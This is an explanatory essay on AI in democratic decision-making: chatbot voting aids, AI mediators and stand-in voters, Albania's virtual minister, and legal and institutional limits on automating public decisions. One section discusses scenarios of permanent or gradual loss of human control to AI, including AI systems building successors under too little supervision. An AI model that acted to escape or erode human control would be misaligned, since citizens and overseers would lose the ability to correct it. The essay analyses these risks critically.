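In a referendum on a proposed wall, one vote in 20,000 almost never decides the result, so few residents will spend a weekend reading a 300-page engineering report. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that this kind of ignorance is rational. Chatbots weaken his argument, because a resident can ask one what the wall would do to her street and have an answer in two minutes. This is the easiest form of delegation to defend, because she still decides how to vote.

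In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the midterms. In randomised trials with 2,858 people in 2025, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that talking to a chatbot about political issues improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet.

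Chatbots did worse on voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers on logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

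Someone who is given the wrong deadline can lose her vote, but this is an objection to the chatbot's performance, and a company can make its chatbot look up the right answer on the election office's website. A chatbot's emphasis is harder to check. For *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a presidential candidate. The version that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. Whoever writes a popular chatbot's instructions could therefore influence many private conversations at once.

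A company can also influence an election without meaning to. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of invented voters and asked which party suited each one. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in 56% of cases, although the voters' views matched a much wider range of parties.

### Helping a divided group agree

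*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a test of the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in Britain. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought legitimate political decisions come out of free discussion. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings, much as an election combines ballots, and showed the group the winning statement. The members criticised the statement, the system revised it, and the members voted on the result.

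Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements reflected the minority's criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly of people chosen to resemble the British public gave similar results.

The human mediators were other participants, paid extra for good statements, so the experiment doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator. The system also didn't check facts. If most of a group wrongly believed that the wall would double their taxes, it could produce a well-written statement that repeated the error. And agreeing on a statement is easier than making a decision. A group might unanimously support "The town must protect its homes while respecting its history" without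 having decided whether to build the wall.

Later work gives two more reasons for caution. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising large numbers of public comments and found that they tended to underrepresent minority positions. The Habermas Machine may have avoided this because, unlike an ordinary summariser, it predicted each member's ranking and let members object. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. If residents who distrust AI don't take part, even a fair summary of the discussion will leave out their views.

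### Voting on someone's behalf

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective decisions, has proposed giving every citizen a software agent that votes as they would. The agents could consider hundreds of questions a year, which no citizen has time for. In an experiment that Hidalgo published with Gudiño-Rosero and Grandi in 2024, language models were trained on some of the choices Brazilians had made between policies proposed in the country's 2022 presidential election, and then predicted the rest. The models' predictions were more accurate than predictions based on the assumption that everybody supports whatever their preferred candidate proposes.

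How well these predictions work depends on what researchers ask. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which matched their answers to a standard social survey about 69% of the time. The participants matched their own answers about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the model was 85% as accurate as the participants themselves.

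*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between people's answers and those of their AI twins averaged about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The twins did worse on political questions than on social ones, and better for people with more education, more money and moderate views. A twin can often give the right answer even if it captures little about the person it represents. If 90% of a town wants a new clinic, software that answers "yes" for everybody is right 90% of the time, but it can't identify the people who disagree.

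Errors matter less in a vote if they cancel out. Suppose 11,000 residents want the wall and 9,000 don't. If the stand-ins are right about 75% of the people on each side, they cast 8,250 + 2,250 = 10,500 votes for the wall, and it passes, as most residents want. Now suppose they are right about 70% of the supporters and 85% of the opponents. They are more accurate overall, at nearly 77%, but they cast only 7,700 + 1,350 = 9,050 votes for the wall, and it fails.

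Von der Heyde and colleagues (2025) found lopsided errors like these when they asked GPT-3.5 to predict how individual Germans had voted in 2017. It overestimated support for the Greens and the Left. Newer models are much better, but a town would still have to check for such a bias, and it could do that only by asking real voters. In that case, it could simply let 1,000 randomly chosen residents vote. If 55% of the town favoured the wall, a majority of such a sample would back it more than 99 times in 100.

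Even a perfect stand-in would face an objection of principle, because voting, like consenting, is something a person does. A surgeon who knows that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. A stand-in also votes on the views a person held when it learned about her. The Habermas Machine's participants often changed their minds after reading each other's views, and a resident who never hears about her neighbour's boat has no chance to change hers.

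Hidalgo's defenders could fairly reply that many citizens don't vote at all, so a predicted vote would give them more influence than they have now. But a less drastic version would also give them more influence. The agent could draft a vote, explain it, and cast it only if the citizen approves. This would be decision support, which carries the familiar danger that people stop reading the drafts after they have seen many of them.

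### An AI minister in Albania

Many people tell pollsters they are open to AI politicians. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm that had access to respondents' data. 51% of Europeans and 66% of Spaniards were in favour, while 69% of Britons were against. Voters have been less keen when they had the option. Steve Endacott, a British businessman, ran for parliament in 2024 as "AI Steve", promising to vote as his chatbot's users directed, and got 179 votes. His result is weak evidence because fringe candidates rarely do well, but the poll may also have measured disgust with politicians more than confidence in software.

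Albania went furthest, at least in its announcements. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted Diella, already the virtual assistant on the government's website, to minister and promised "100% incorruptible" public tenders, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports. Rama's idea wasn't foolish, because software has no relatives bidding for contracts.

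Diella is not legally a minister. The decree that reappointed Rama made him responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, as quoted by The Independent. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the presidency explained that this clause gave the prime minister a specific function, and that the president had so far appointed only him. The president approved the rest of the cabinet on 15 September, and Diella was not on the list. DW reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. Newsday reported that the president avoided calling the role a ministerial post and that an opposition leader called it unconstitutional.

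Rama then showed parliament a video in which the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, defended its appointment and said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members, who said Diella was a way to hide corruption, protested so loudly that the session ended after 25 minutes. Diella's clearest effect on Albanian democracy that day was to help parliament approve the government's programme without the usual debate.

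Diella does not seem to have made any decisions. A month after the appointment, DW found no evidence of a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist told it that Diella was "just a chatbot". The government had published no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. In August 2026 Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere* still described using the avatar against corruption as a plan. It also reported, based on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, that prosecutors had opened a major investigation into the state agency that built Diella. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) says the allegation is bid-rigging. Rama still supports the project, and in September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state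 more accountable (Zëri's *Rama*, 2026).

The investigation concerns people, so it leaves open whether software can score bids honestly. But honest scoring may not be enough to reduce corruption. Suppose the town lets AI award the contract for the wall. An honest firm bids $36 million and the mayor's friend bids $40 million. The rules give up to 50 points for price, so the honest firm gets 50 and the friend 45. The mayor also had a rule added that gives up to 50 points for experience on this river, where only the friend has worked. The friend gets 50 for that and the honest firm 20. The friend wins by 95 to 70, even though the software applied the rules perfectly. The town would also have to watch who writes the rules.

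Under the decree, Rama answers for Diella. That is better than having a minister nobody could dismiss, but it undermines the claim that the system would be independent of politicians.

### Is a correct choice enough?

Suppose an AI system would make better policy than the council. There is a little evidence that AI can design rules people like. Koster and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game in which some started with much more money than others, and trained an AI system to share out the returns in whatever way would win the most votes. Players preferred its scheme to several taken from familiar political theories. The players still had the vote, though, and Koster and colleagues said they were not arguing for government by AI.

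The argument for bypassing voters goes back to Plato, who compared a democracy to a ship whose crew ignores the only person who knows how to navigate. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that because voters impose their decisions on other people, including children and those who voted the other way, they owe those people competence, just as jurors owe it to a defendant. One standard reply is that rule by the knowledgeable would mean rule by the educated, who would look after themselves. AI weakens that reply because a program has no social class, although the company that trains it has its own interests.

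David Estlund's reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008) applies whoever the experts are. He accepts that some people know better, but asks, "what makes you boss?" A neighbour who gives excellent advice about your marriage doesn't get to run it. On this view, a town governs itself by making its own choices, so if a machine picks the plan for the river, the plan isn't the town's own, even if it is the right one.

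But a resident who votes against the wall and gets it anyway didn't choose it either. Estlund's side can answer that she had the same share in the decision as anyone else, and that she can campaign to reverse it. Self-government also allows voters to leave some decisions to others, if elected people set the goal and can take the power back. The town will let engineers set the height of the wall, and many countries let central banks set interest rates. So the town could let AI design the wall without much loss. Choosing between the wall and the harbour is different, because that sets the goal.

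John Danaher raised a further objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in them and understand them. Algorithms threaten both conditions, because the better they get, the less people can follow or contribute to the decisions. One response is to keep algorithms out of government, but then citizens lose the benefits. Another is to accommodate them, for instance by making the systems easier to understand or by improving people's abilities. Danaher doubted that either would work well enough.

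His standard is too strict if it requires every citizen to understand every decision, since hardly anybody understands how a central bank models inflation. A more reasonable standard is that people independent of the government can check how a system reached its result, and that citizens can act on the findings. Language models can now explain a policy at whatever level a reader wants, but their explanations, like an AI judge's reasons, may not give the real grounds.

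### Authority that nobody can take back

Voters could also choose to hand over power permanently. If 55% of the town voted to let an AI system make all its decisions from then on, the choice would look democratic, but it would take away the future votes of the other 45% and of every child in the town. John Stuart Mill argued that a person's freedom doesn't include the right to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting him choose. The argument is stronger for a town, because the majority would be giving up other people's freedom as well as their own.

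Constitutions protect minorities by binding later generations, and an AI system that the government can switch off is a poor check on that government. Defenders of permanent AI authority can point to both facts. But constitutions protect minorities and check governments without being unchangeable, since people can amend them, courts can reinterpret them, and judges retire.

In 2016, an investment fund called The DAO gave something close to final authority to ordinary software, not AI. Investors put in around $150 million under terms that gave the code precedence over any human description of what it did. In June, somebody used a flaw in the code to take about $50 million, which the fund's terms arguably allowed. But most of the people who ran Ethereum, the computer network that hosted the fund, agreed to rewrite the network's records and return the money, ending the code's final authority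 after less than three months. They could do this only because they still controlled the computers and knew how to change them. A government that had dismissed everyone able to do the work might be unable to take back the authority it had delegated.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think people could lose control without any such vote, and without any AI system seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Firms need workers and customers. If AI does the work, these institutions can neglect people's wishes with less risk to themselves. Losing influence over one institution can also weaken people's influence over others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on lobbying, a government that relies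 on those companies for taxes has more reason to listen to them, and culture increasingly made by AI may persuade people to accept the change.

In rich countries, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, so governments depend heavily on people having jobs. States that live on oil revenue instead have often been less democratic. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Pensioners don't work either, yet politicians fear losing their votes. These examples suggest that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, as long as the votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that no country has yet tested what happens when almost nobody's labour is needed. AI might also strengthen citizens, for example by giving each of them legal help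 at any hour. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible incentives, but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be.

If they are right, rules that reserve decisions for people won't be enough. The town council could still vote on the river without any AI involvement, but have less and less reason to care what the residents think.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to argue about this in public in the autumn of 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard that became the essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which presents his own views, not the company's. The title refers to a belief in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," Ball said, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean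 Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes an employee of a big AI lab who could see no outcome except a hopefully benevolent AI ruling over humanity, though he would have preferred a different one.

On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, it reported that many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) take over some of their decisions. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine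 human oversight.

Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. Amodei told the New York Times in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. That last remark is a principled objection to the view that better performance always justifies handing decisions to AI.

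Executives at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that people should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* for Newsweek. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that more autonomy in such tasks is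 "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). But he would consider slowing or stopping some uses, to soften job losses or to keep AI from building its own successors with too little supervision.

He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his previous remarks.

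We can't tell from unnamed sources how many Anthropic employees hold the view, and an employee's opinion isn't company policy. In public, Amodei and Altman disagree less than the quarrel suggests. Constantin quotes Amodei as calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI, and Castro quotes Altman using the same phrase about gradually handing over society's future.

Amodei's distinction works well for his own examples. A cancer drug either shrinks tumours safely or it doesn't, and a regulator can withdraw it. The distinction works less well inside government, where completing a task can be a way of governing. When the Arkansas software calculated Tammy Dobbs's hours of home care, it also determined how much help the state owed her. Applying the distinction there means asking whether the task includes choosing a goal on other people's behalf, and whether those people can still change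 it. By that test, the council could delegate the design of the flood wall to an AI system, but not the decision about how much the harbour is worth, even if it called that decision a cost-benefit calculation.

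## Who should draw the line, and by what means?

Suppose the town council accepts that AI may design its flood wall but may not decide how much the harbour is worth. Somebody still has to judge whether a particular program is designing the wall or valuing the harbour. Engineers and managers could do this, since they can measure a system's accuracy and its confidence in each answer. An institution with authority over them, such as a legislature, a licensing board or a citizens' assembly, could do it instead.

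### What measurement can do

Engineers have good tools for drawing this line. They can set a confidence threshold below which the software passes a case to a person. They can log what the software recommended and how long an official looked at it, which would have settled much of the argument about Uber's reviewers in Kraków. They can also track the escalation rate, the share of cases that reach a person. Rules like these treat every case alike, and outsiders can test whether they work.

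A simple calculation can even set the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that the software's decision is wrong, *L* the harm a wrong decision would do, and *c* the cost of having a person check it. If the person reliably corrects errors, a check is worthwhile when

p × L > c

Suppose it costs the relief agency $40 to have a person check a decision. If wrongly refusing a family does $8,000 of harm, a person should check every refusal with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If wrongly approving a claim does $400 of harm, the threshold for approvals is 10%. This is a good argument for rules like *AllotNet*'s, which are stricter about refusals.

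A threshold works only if the software's confidence is reliably lower when it is wrong. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Under a rule that sent only low-confidence warnings to a person, he would not have reviewed it.

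### A test with 40 fields

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, propose a scoring protocol for deciding whether to automate a role. The protocol isn't the bank's official policy. An analyst fills in 40 fields about the role, 29 of which affect the result. The role then has to pass five gates in order.

| Gate | What it measures | If the role fails |
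|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Whether automation saves at least 15% | Keep the person |
| Lost know-how | How much the work depends on experience that nobody has written down, and how serious errors are | Keep the person |
| Fragility | How badly the organisation would cope if the software failed | Keep the person |
| Regulatory exposure | Legal duties, past sanctions and the cost of bringing people back | AI does the work and a person supervises |
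| Lost trust | Customers' expectations, the brand and staff morale | AI assists and a person decides |

The last four scores run from 0 to 1, and a role fails at 0.70. A role that passes every gate also gets a weighted average:

0.30 × know-how + 0.25 × fragility + 0.30 × regulation + 0.15 × trust

If the average is 0.60 or more, a person has to supervise, because several moderate risks can add up to a serious one. Otherwise the organisation can automate the role.

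Rodríguez Arias and colleagues apply this to four invented roles. Automating any of them would yield a net benefit of 50%, so a manager who looked only at costs would automate all four. Invoice entry passes every test. Sorting urgent computer failures fails on fragility (0.82), because there is no manual backup and five other systems depend on it. Coaching managers fails on trust (0.83), and senior architects' reviews of major designs fail on know-how (0.80).

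This is an improvement on a manager's hunch. The same inputs always give the same result, no language model affects the score, and an auditor can reconstruct the decision years later. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published formula. There seems to be one in the fragility score, which is lower if the role detects new kinds of threat, even though removing someone who does this should make an organisation more fragile.

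But a legislature can't use the score to decide whether to require a person, because one of the fields records whether the law already does. In one example, a British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, so a person must supervise the software. If the analyst changes the field for existing law from yes to no, the score falls to 0.68 and the role passes the gate.

The weights are also a matter of judgment, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues call their order "an editorial choice". They give trust the lowest weight, partly because they think a firm can win it back within three to five years. Suppose a role scores 0.55 for know-how, 0.60 for fragility, 0.50 for regulation and 0.69 for trust. Its weighted average is 0.57, so the bank can automate it. A charity that gave trust a weight of 0.40 and the other three 0.20 each would score the same role at 0.61 and keep a supervisor.

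The people affected by a decision have little influence on its score. No scored field covers whether they can appeal, and the "stakeholder concerns" field doesn't count towards the result. The protocol can therefore allow software to make a loan decision under supervision but require a person to coach the bank's managers. Those priorities may suit a bank that wants to protect itself, but they would be strange for a society.

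There is no evidence yet that the protocol leads to better decisions. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing it with past cases of automation but have no results, and they haven't measured whether two analysts would fill in the fields the same way.

### Why measurement isn't enough

One argument for involving institutions is that AI keeps improving, so a line based on what machines do badly will eventually disappear. The Santander protocol assumes that fragility falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable. A role that fails today at 0.78 would pass in five years at 0.68, without anyone having considered whether a machine ought to have it. This argument works for principled objections, but if the only objection was about performance, the line should move. Somebody should therefore state in advance which kind of objection a limit rests on. Otherwise, its defenders can find a new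 flaw every time engineers fix the last one.

Another argument is that human and machine decisions are increasingly hard to separate. *The right to human decision* predicts that hybrid decision-makers will blur the distinction further. A caseworker might ask a model for a summary, reject some of its points and accept half of its draft, while a second model checks her work. No log can show how much of the decision was hers. Legislators have the same problem. The California Hospital Association complained that AB 1979, the state's bill on clinical AI, failed to distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. However, a law can make one person responsible for the result regardless of how much the AI contributed, just as a captain is responsible for a ship's course when the autopilot is steering.

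Better software design also can't fix a reviewer's workload or incentives. A designer could make the program wait five minutes before accepting an approval, but a manager who needs 300 approvals a day will have the delay removed. Protecting the reviewer requires power over her employer. California's AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have barred employers from punishing health workers "based solely on" a decision to override or rely on software's advice, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Even that might not have protected a nurse, since a hospital could have said it disciplined her for being slow as well as for the override.

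The best argument is that someone needs the authority to choose which values count. The relief agency can measure how often its software is wrong, but not how much a wrongful refusal matters. If it counted only its own budget, it would put that harm at zero, because refusing people saves money. The formula above would then require no checks on refusals. The agency would have calculated correctly, but from a number it had no right to choose for the families.

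A bank has a reasonable claim to choose how much weight each factor gets when deciding how to coach its managers. Its claim is weaker for decisions about loan applicants, who can't influence the bank and may have nowhere else to borrow. A public agency's claim is weaker still, because its power over people comes from the law. When a decision affects outsiders, the software's owner therefore shouldn't be the only one to choose the weights, even if software then applies them.

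### Five ways to set a limit

| Means | Example | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A reserve in statute | Germany bans fully automated administrative decisions where officials have discretion | Parliament |
| A list of high-risk uses | The EU AI Act requires human oversight for listed uses | EU lawmakers, with updates by the Commission |
| A professional licence | Only a licensed person may practise medicine in California | The legislature and licensing boards |
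| Collective bargaining | German works councils must agree to guidelines on hiring and dismissal | Employers and workers' representatives |
| A citizens' assembly | Two English citizens' juries weighed accuracy against explanations | Members of the public, who can only advise |

### The human reserve in Spain and Germany

Juli Ponce Solé, a law professor in Barcelona, introduced the phrase *reserva de humanidad*, or human reserve, into Spain's debate on AI in 2019. His *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024) argues that software should not make administrative decisions on its own where the law leaves officials a choice, though it could still assist them. He compares this limit to the Spanish rule that reserves certain public powers for career civil servants, whose status protects them from political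 and private pressure.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act already lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if the law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Software could confirm that someone is old enough for a permit, but it could not decide alone whether their hardship justifies waiving the fee. Separate German codes for taxes and social benefits let software decide unless something about the case calls for an official. Catalonia allows automation only for decisions that a program can make using objective criteria.

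Elsewhere in Spain the reserve is weaker. The government's 2021 charter of digital rights reserves discretionary decisions for people, but it allows exceptions and isn't binding. Galicia's AI law, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), lists the human reserve among the principles for the regional government. According to the law's preamble, however, these principles add no requirements for high-risk systems beyond those in EU law.

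Some of Ponce Solé's arguments are already out of date. He thought that AI lacked empathy, could not reason from incomplete evidence to the best explanation, and could not give proper legal reasons. He tied these claims to the technology of 2023 and didn't expect it to change in the short or medium term. Current models reason from incomplete evidence and write legal reasons, though it is uncertain whether those reasons produced the decision. His precaution made sense at the time, but it needs a different justification as a permanent rule.

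His slogan is "No Automation Without Representation." He thinks elected representatives should set the limits on automating public power instead of leaving them to the government's own regulations. Parliament wouldn't need to approve each program, but it would have to pass a reasonably detailed framework. This argument would apply even if the software were perfect.

Other Spanish scholars see no general objection to automating discretion. Eduardo Gamero, for example, argues that discretion exists so that authorities can adapt to circumstances, and that an algorithm may sometimes be the best way to do so. But a rule about "discretion" covers both choices that are mostly estimates, such as how long to close a road for repairs, and choices where officials have to weigh one person's claim against another's. His argument is convincing for the first kind but less so for the second.

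These reserves also prohibit only *full* automation. Spanish law defines an automated act as one in which no public employee directly took part, so a decision that an employee merely rubber-stamped might fall outside the definition.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act regulates the automation of discretionary decisions rather than banning it. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that marks exams, selects job applicants, assesses claims for public benefits or helps judges apply the law. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The organisation that uses the system has to provide the overseers.

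Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows AI to support judges but states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital can guide how courts interpret the Act but doesn't create a separate duty. For most other listed uses, the Act requires that someone be able to intervene, a lower standard than having a person make the decision. Ponce Solé notes that Article 14 doesn't apply outside the high-risk category.

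The list is easier to update than a statute because the Commission can add uses, within the areas the Act already covers, without a new law. But the list also depends on technical work. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, and the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Engineers still have to work out how to test whether the oversight that lawmakers require is effective.

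### Licences

Under California law, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, according to the Medical Board of California. AI therefore may not diagnose or treat patients on its own, however good it is. Doctors may use it, and don't always need to see the patient in person, as long as they meet the standard of care, which is the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would show in the same circumstances.

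The standard can change with medical practice, without a new law. If careful doctors come to rely on an AI system for reading scans, a doctor who ignores it might eventually fall below the standard. Licensing also means that the person treating a patient has something to lose by doing the job badly. But a licence doesn't make its holder good at overseeing software. The legislator who wrote AB 1979 cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model.

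Licensing also gives professions and their employers a strong interest in where the line goes. An early version of AB 1979 would have banned AI for any task that replaces a professional's judgment, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. Hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed the bill or demanded changes, and lawmakers narrowed the ban to AI that independently performs clinical functions requiring a licence.

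### Unions and the California package

Collective bargaining can set limits one workplace at a time. In German firms where employees have elected a works council, the employer needs the council's consent for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. Since 2021 the law has made clear that this includes guidelines drawn up with AI. Workers often know about problems that a regulator would miss. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson (*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026) that her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy.

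California's unions used their political power to win laws that cover workers without a union. They backed nine AI bills in 2026 and said that Governor Newsom's decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two, one on AI therapy and the other on protecting health workers who override software. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) celebrated the law on dismissals, SB 947, and the bans on software that infers workers' emotions and on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

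It's hard to tell how much the unions' pressure mattered. Newsom vetoed a bill on dismissals in 2025 and later signed a new one, but the legislature had weakened it first. Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) reports that the changes included removing an appeals process for workers. The package shows that organised workers can get limits passed, but patients, benefit claimants and rejected job applicants seldom have organisations whose support a future presidential candidate needs.

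### Citizens' assemblies

An assembly could give those people a voice. Its organisers choose members to reflect the population, let them question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two English citizens' juries, with 36 members in total, that considered whether to accept less accurate AI in return for explanations of its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy.

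These jurors had days to think about a trade-off that a poll covers in one question, and most had no job or product to protect. But 36 people are a small sample, and nobody had to follow their advice. Governments can give assemblies more influence, as Ireland did when it held a referendum in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's restrictions on abortion. For a decision about benefits, organisers could reserve places for claimants, who might otherwise be a small minority of the members.

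### Jobs, delays and bad habits

Any of these institutions can set bad limits. Many people suspect that rules requiring a person to make decisions mainly protect existing jobs. Union leaders sometimes argue for human control and job protection together. According to National Nurses United, Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's labour federation, said that AB 2575 would ensure that people control AI tools and that the tools "do not replace our jobs".

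A self-interested argument can still be correct. One way to test a rule is to ask whether it would still serve a purpose if everyone it protects were guaranteed another job at the same pay. A worker facing dismissal would still want someone to hear his side, so a rule requiring that passes the test. A rule that a college must list a human instructor for each course would lose much of its point if the instructor made no decisions. Lawmakers can address job losses more directly, as in SB 951, another bill in the package, which requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI.

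A more serious objection is that a limit can harm people by making them wait. Suppose 1,000 families apply to the relief agency after the flood, and five officers can each decide eight cases a day. If the law requires an officer to decide every case, the last family waits 25 working days. If software can approve the 600 clearest cases immediately and officers decide only the other 400, nobody waits more than ten. A limit should therefore cover as few decisions as its justification requires, and lawmakers should weigh the harm done by waiting against the limit's benefits.

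Limits can also preserve bad human practice. Card and Giuliano studied an American school district that used a screening test for its gifted programmes and identified many Black and Hispanic pupils whom adults had overlooked. The district could not have introduced the test if a law had reserved places for children recommended by teachers.

A legislature could give a rule an expiry date. It might require officials to decide benefit appeals for five years, after which the rule would end unless lawmakers renewed it. This suits performance objections, because to renew the rule someone would have to show that officials still did better than machines. It suits principled objections less well, since an industry could get rid of the rule by delaying a vote. For those, a legislature could require regular reviews but keep the rule in force until lawmakers voted to change it. Decisions to automate need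 reviews too. Under the Santander protocol, an organisation would re-evaluate automated roles every quarter and those kept for people every year.

Those reviews would need published error rates for both people and machines. Agencies often test software before they buy it but have no comparable figures for their own staff. An outside expert could check random samples of decisions by staff and by software, without knowing which made each one. The agency should also report different kinds of error separately. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, officials wrongly refuse 30 people and wrongly approve 50, while software wrongly refuses 40 and wrongly approves 10. The software makes fewer errors in total, 50 compared with 80, but it is more likely to refuse an eligible applicant.

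Where some people prefer a human and others prefer a machine, the law can let the person affected choose. California's AB 1609 requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. A similar right at the relief agency would let the flood victim choose whether a human or a machine handles her appeal, provided the person she reached could change the result. But she shouldn't be able to choose which one ranks her in the queue, because everyone would pick whichever was likely to rank them higher, and each place she gained would push a neighbour down.
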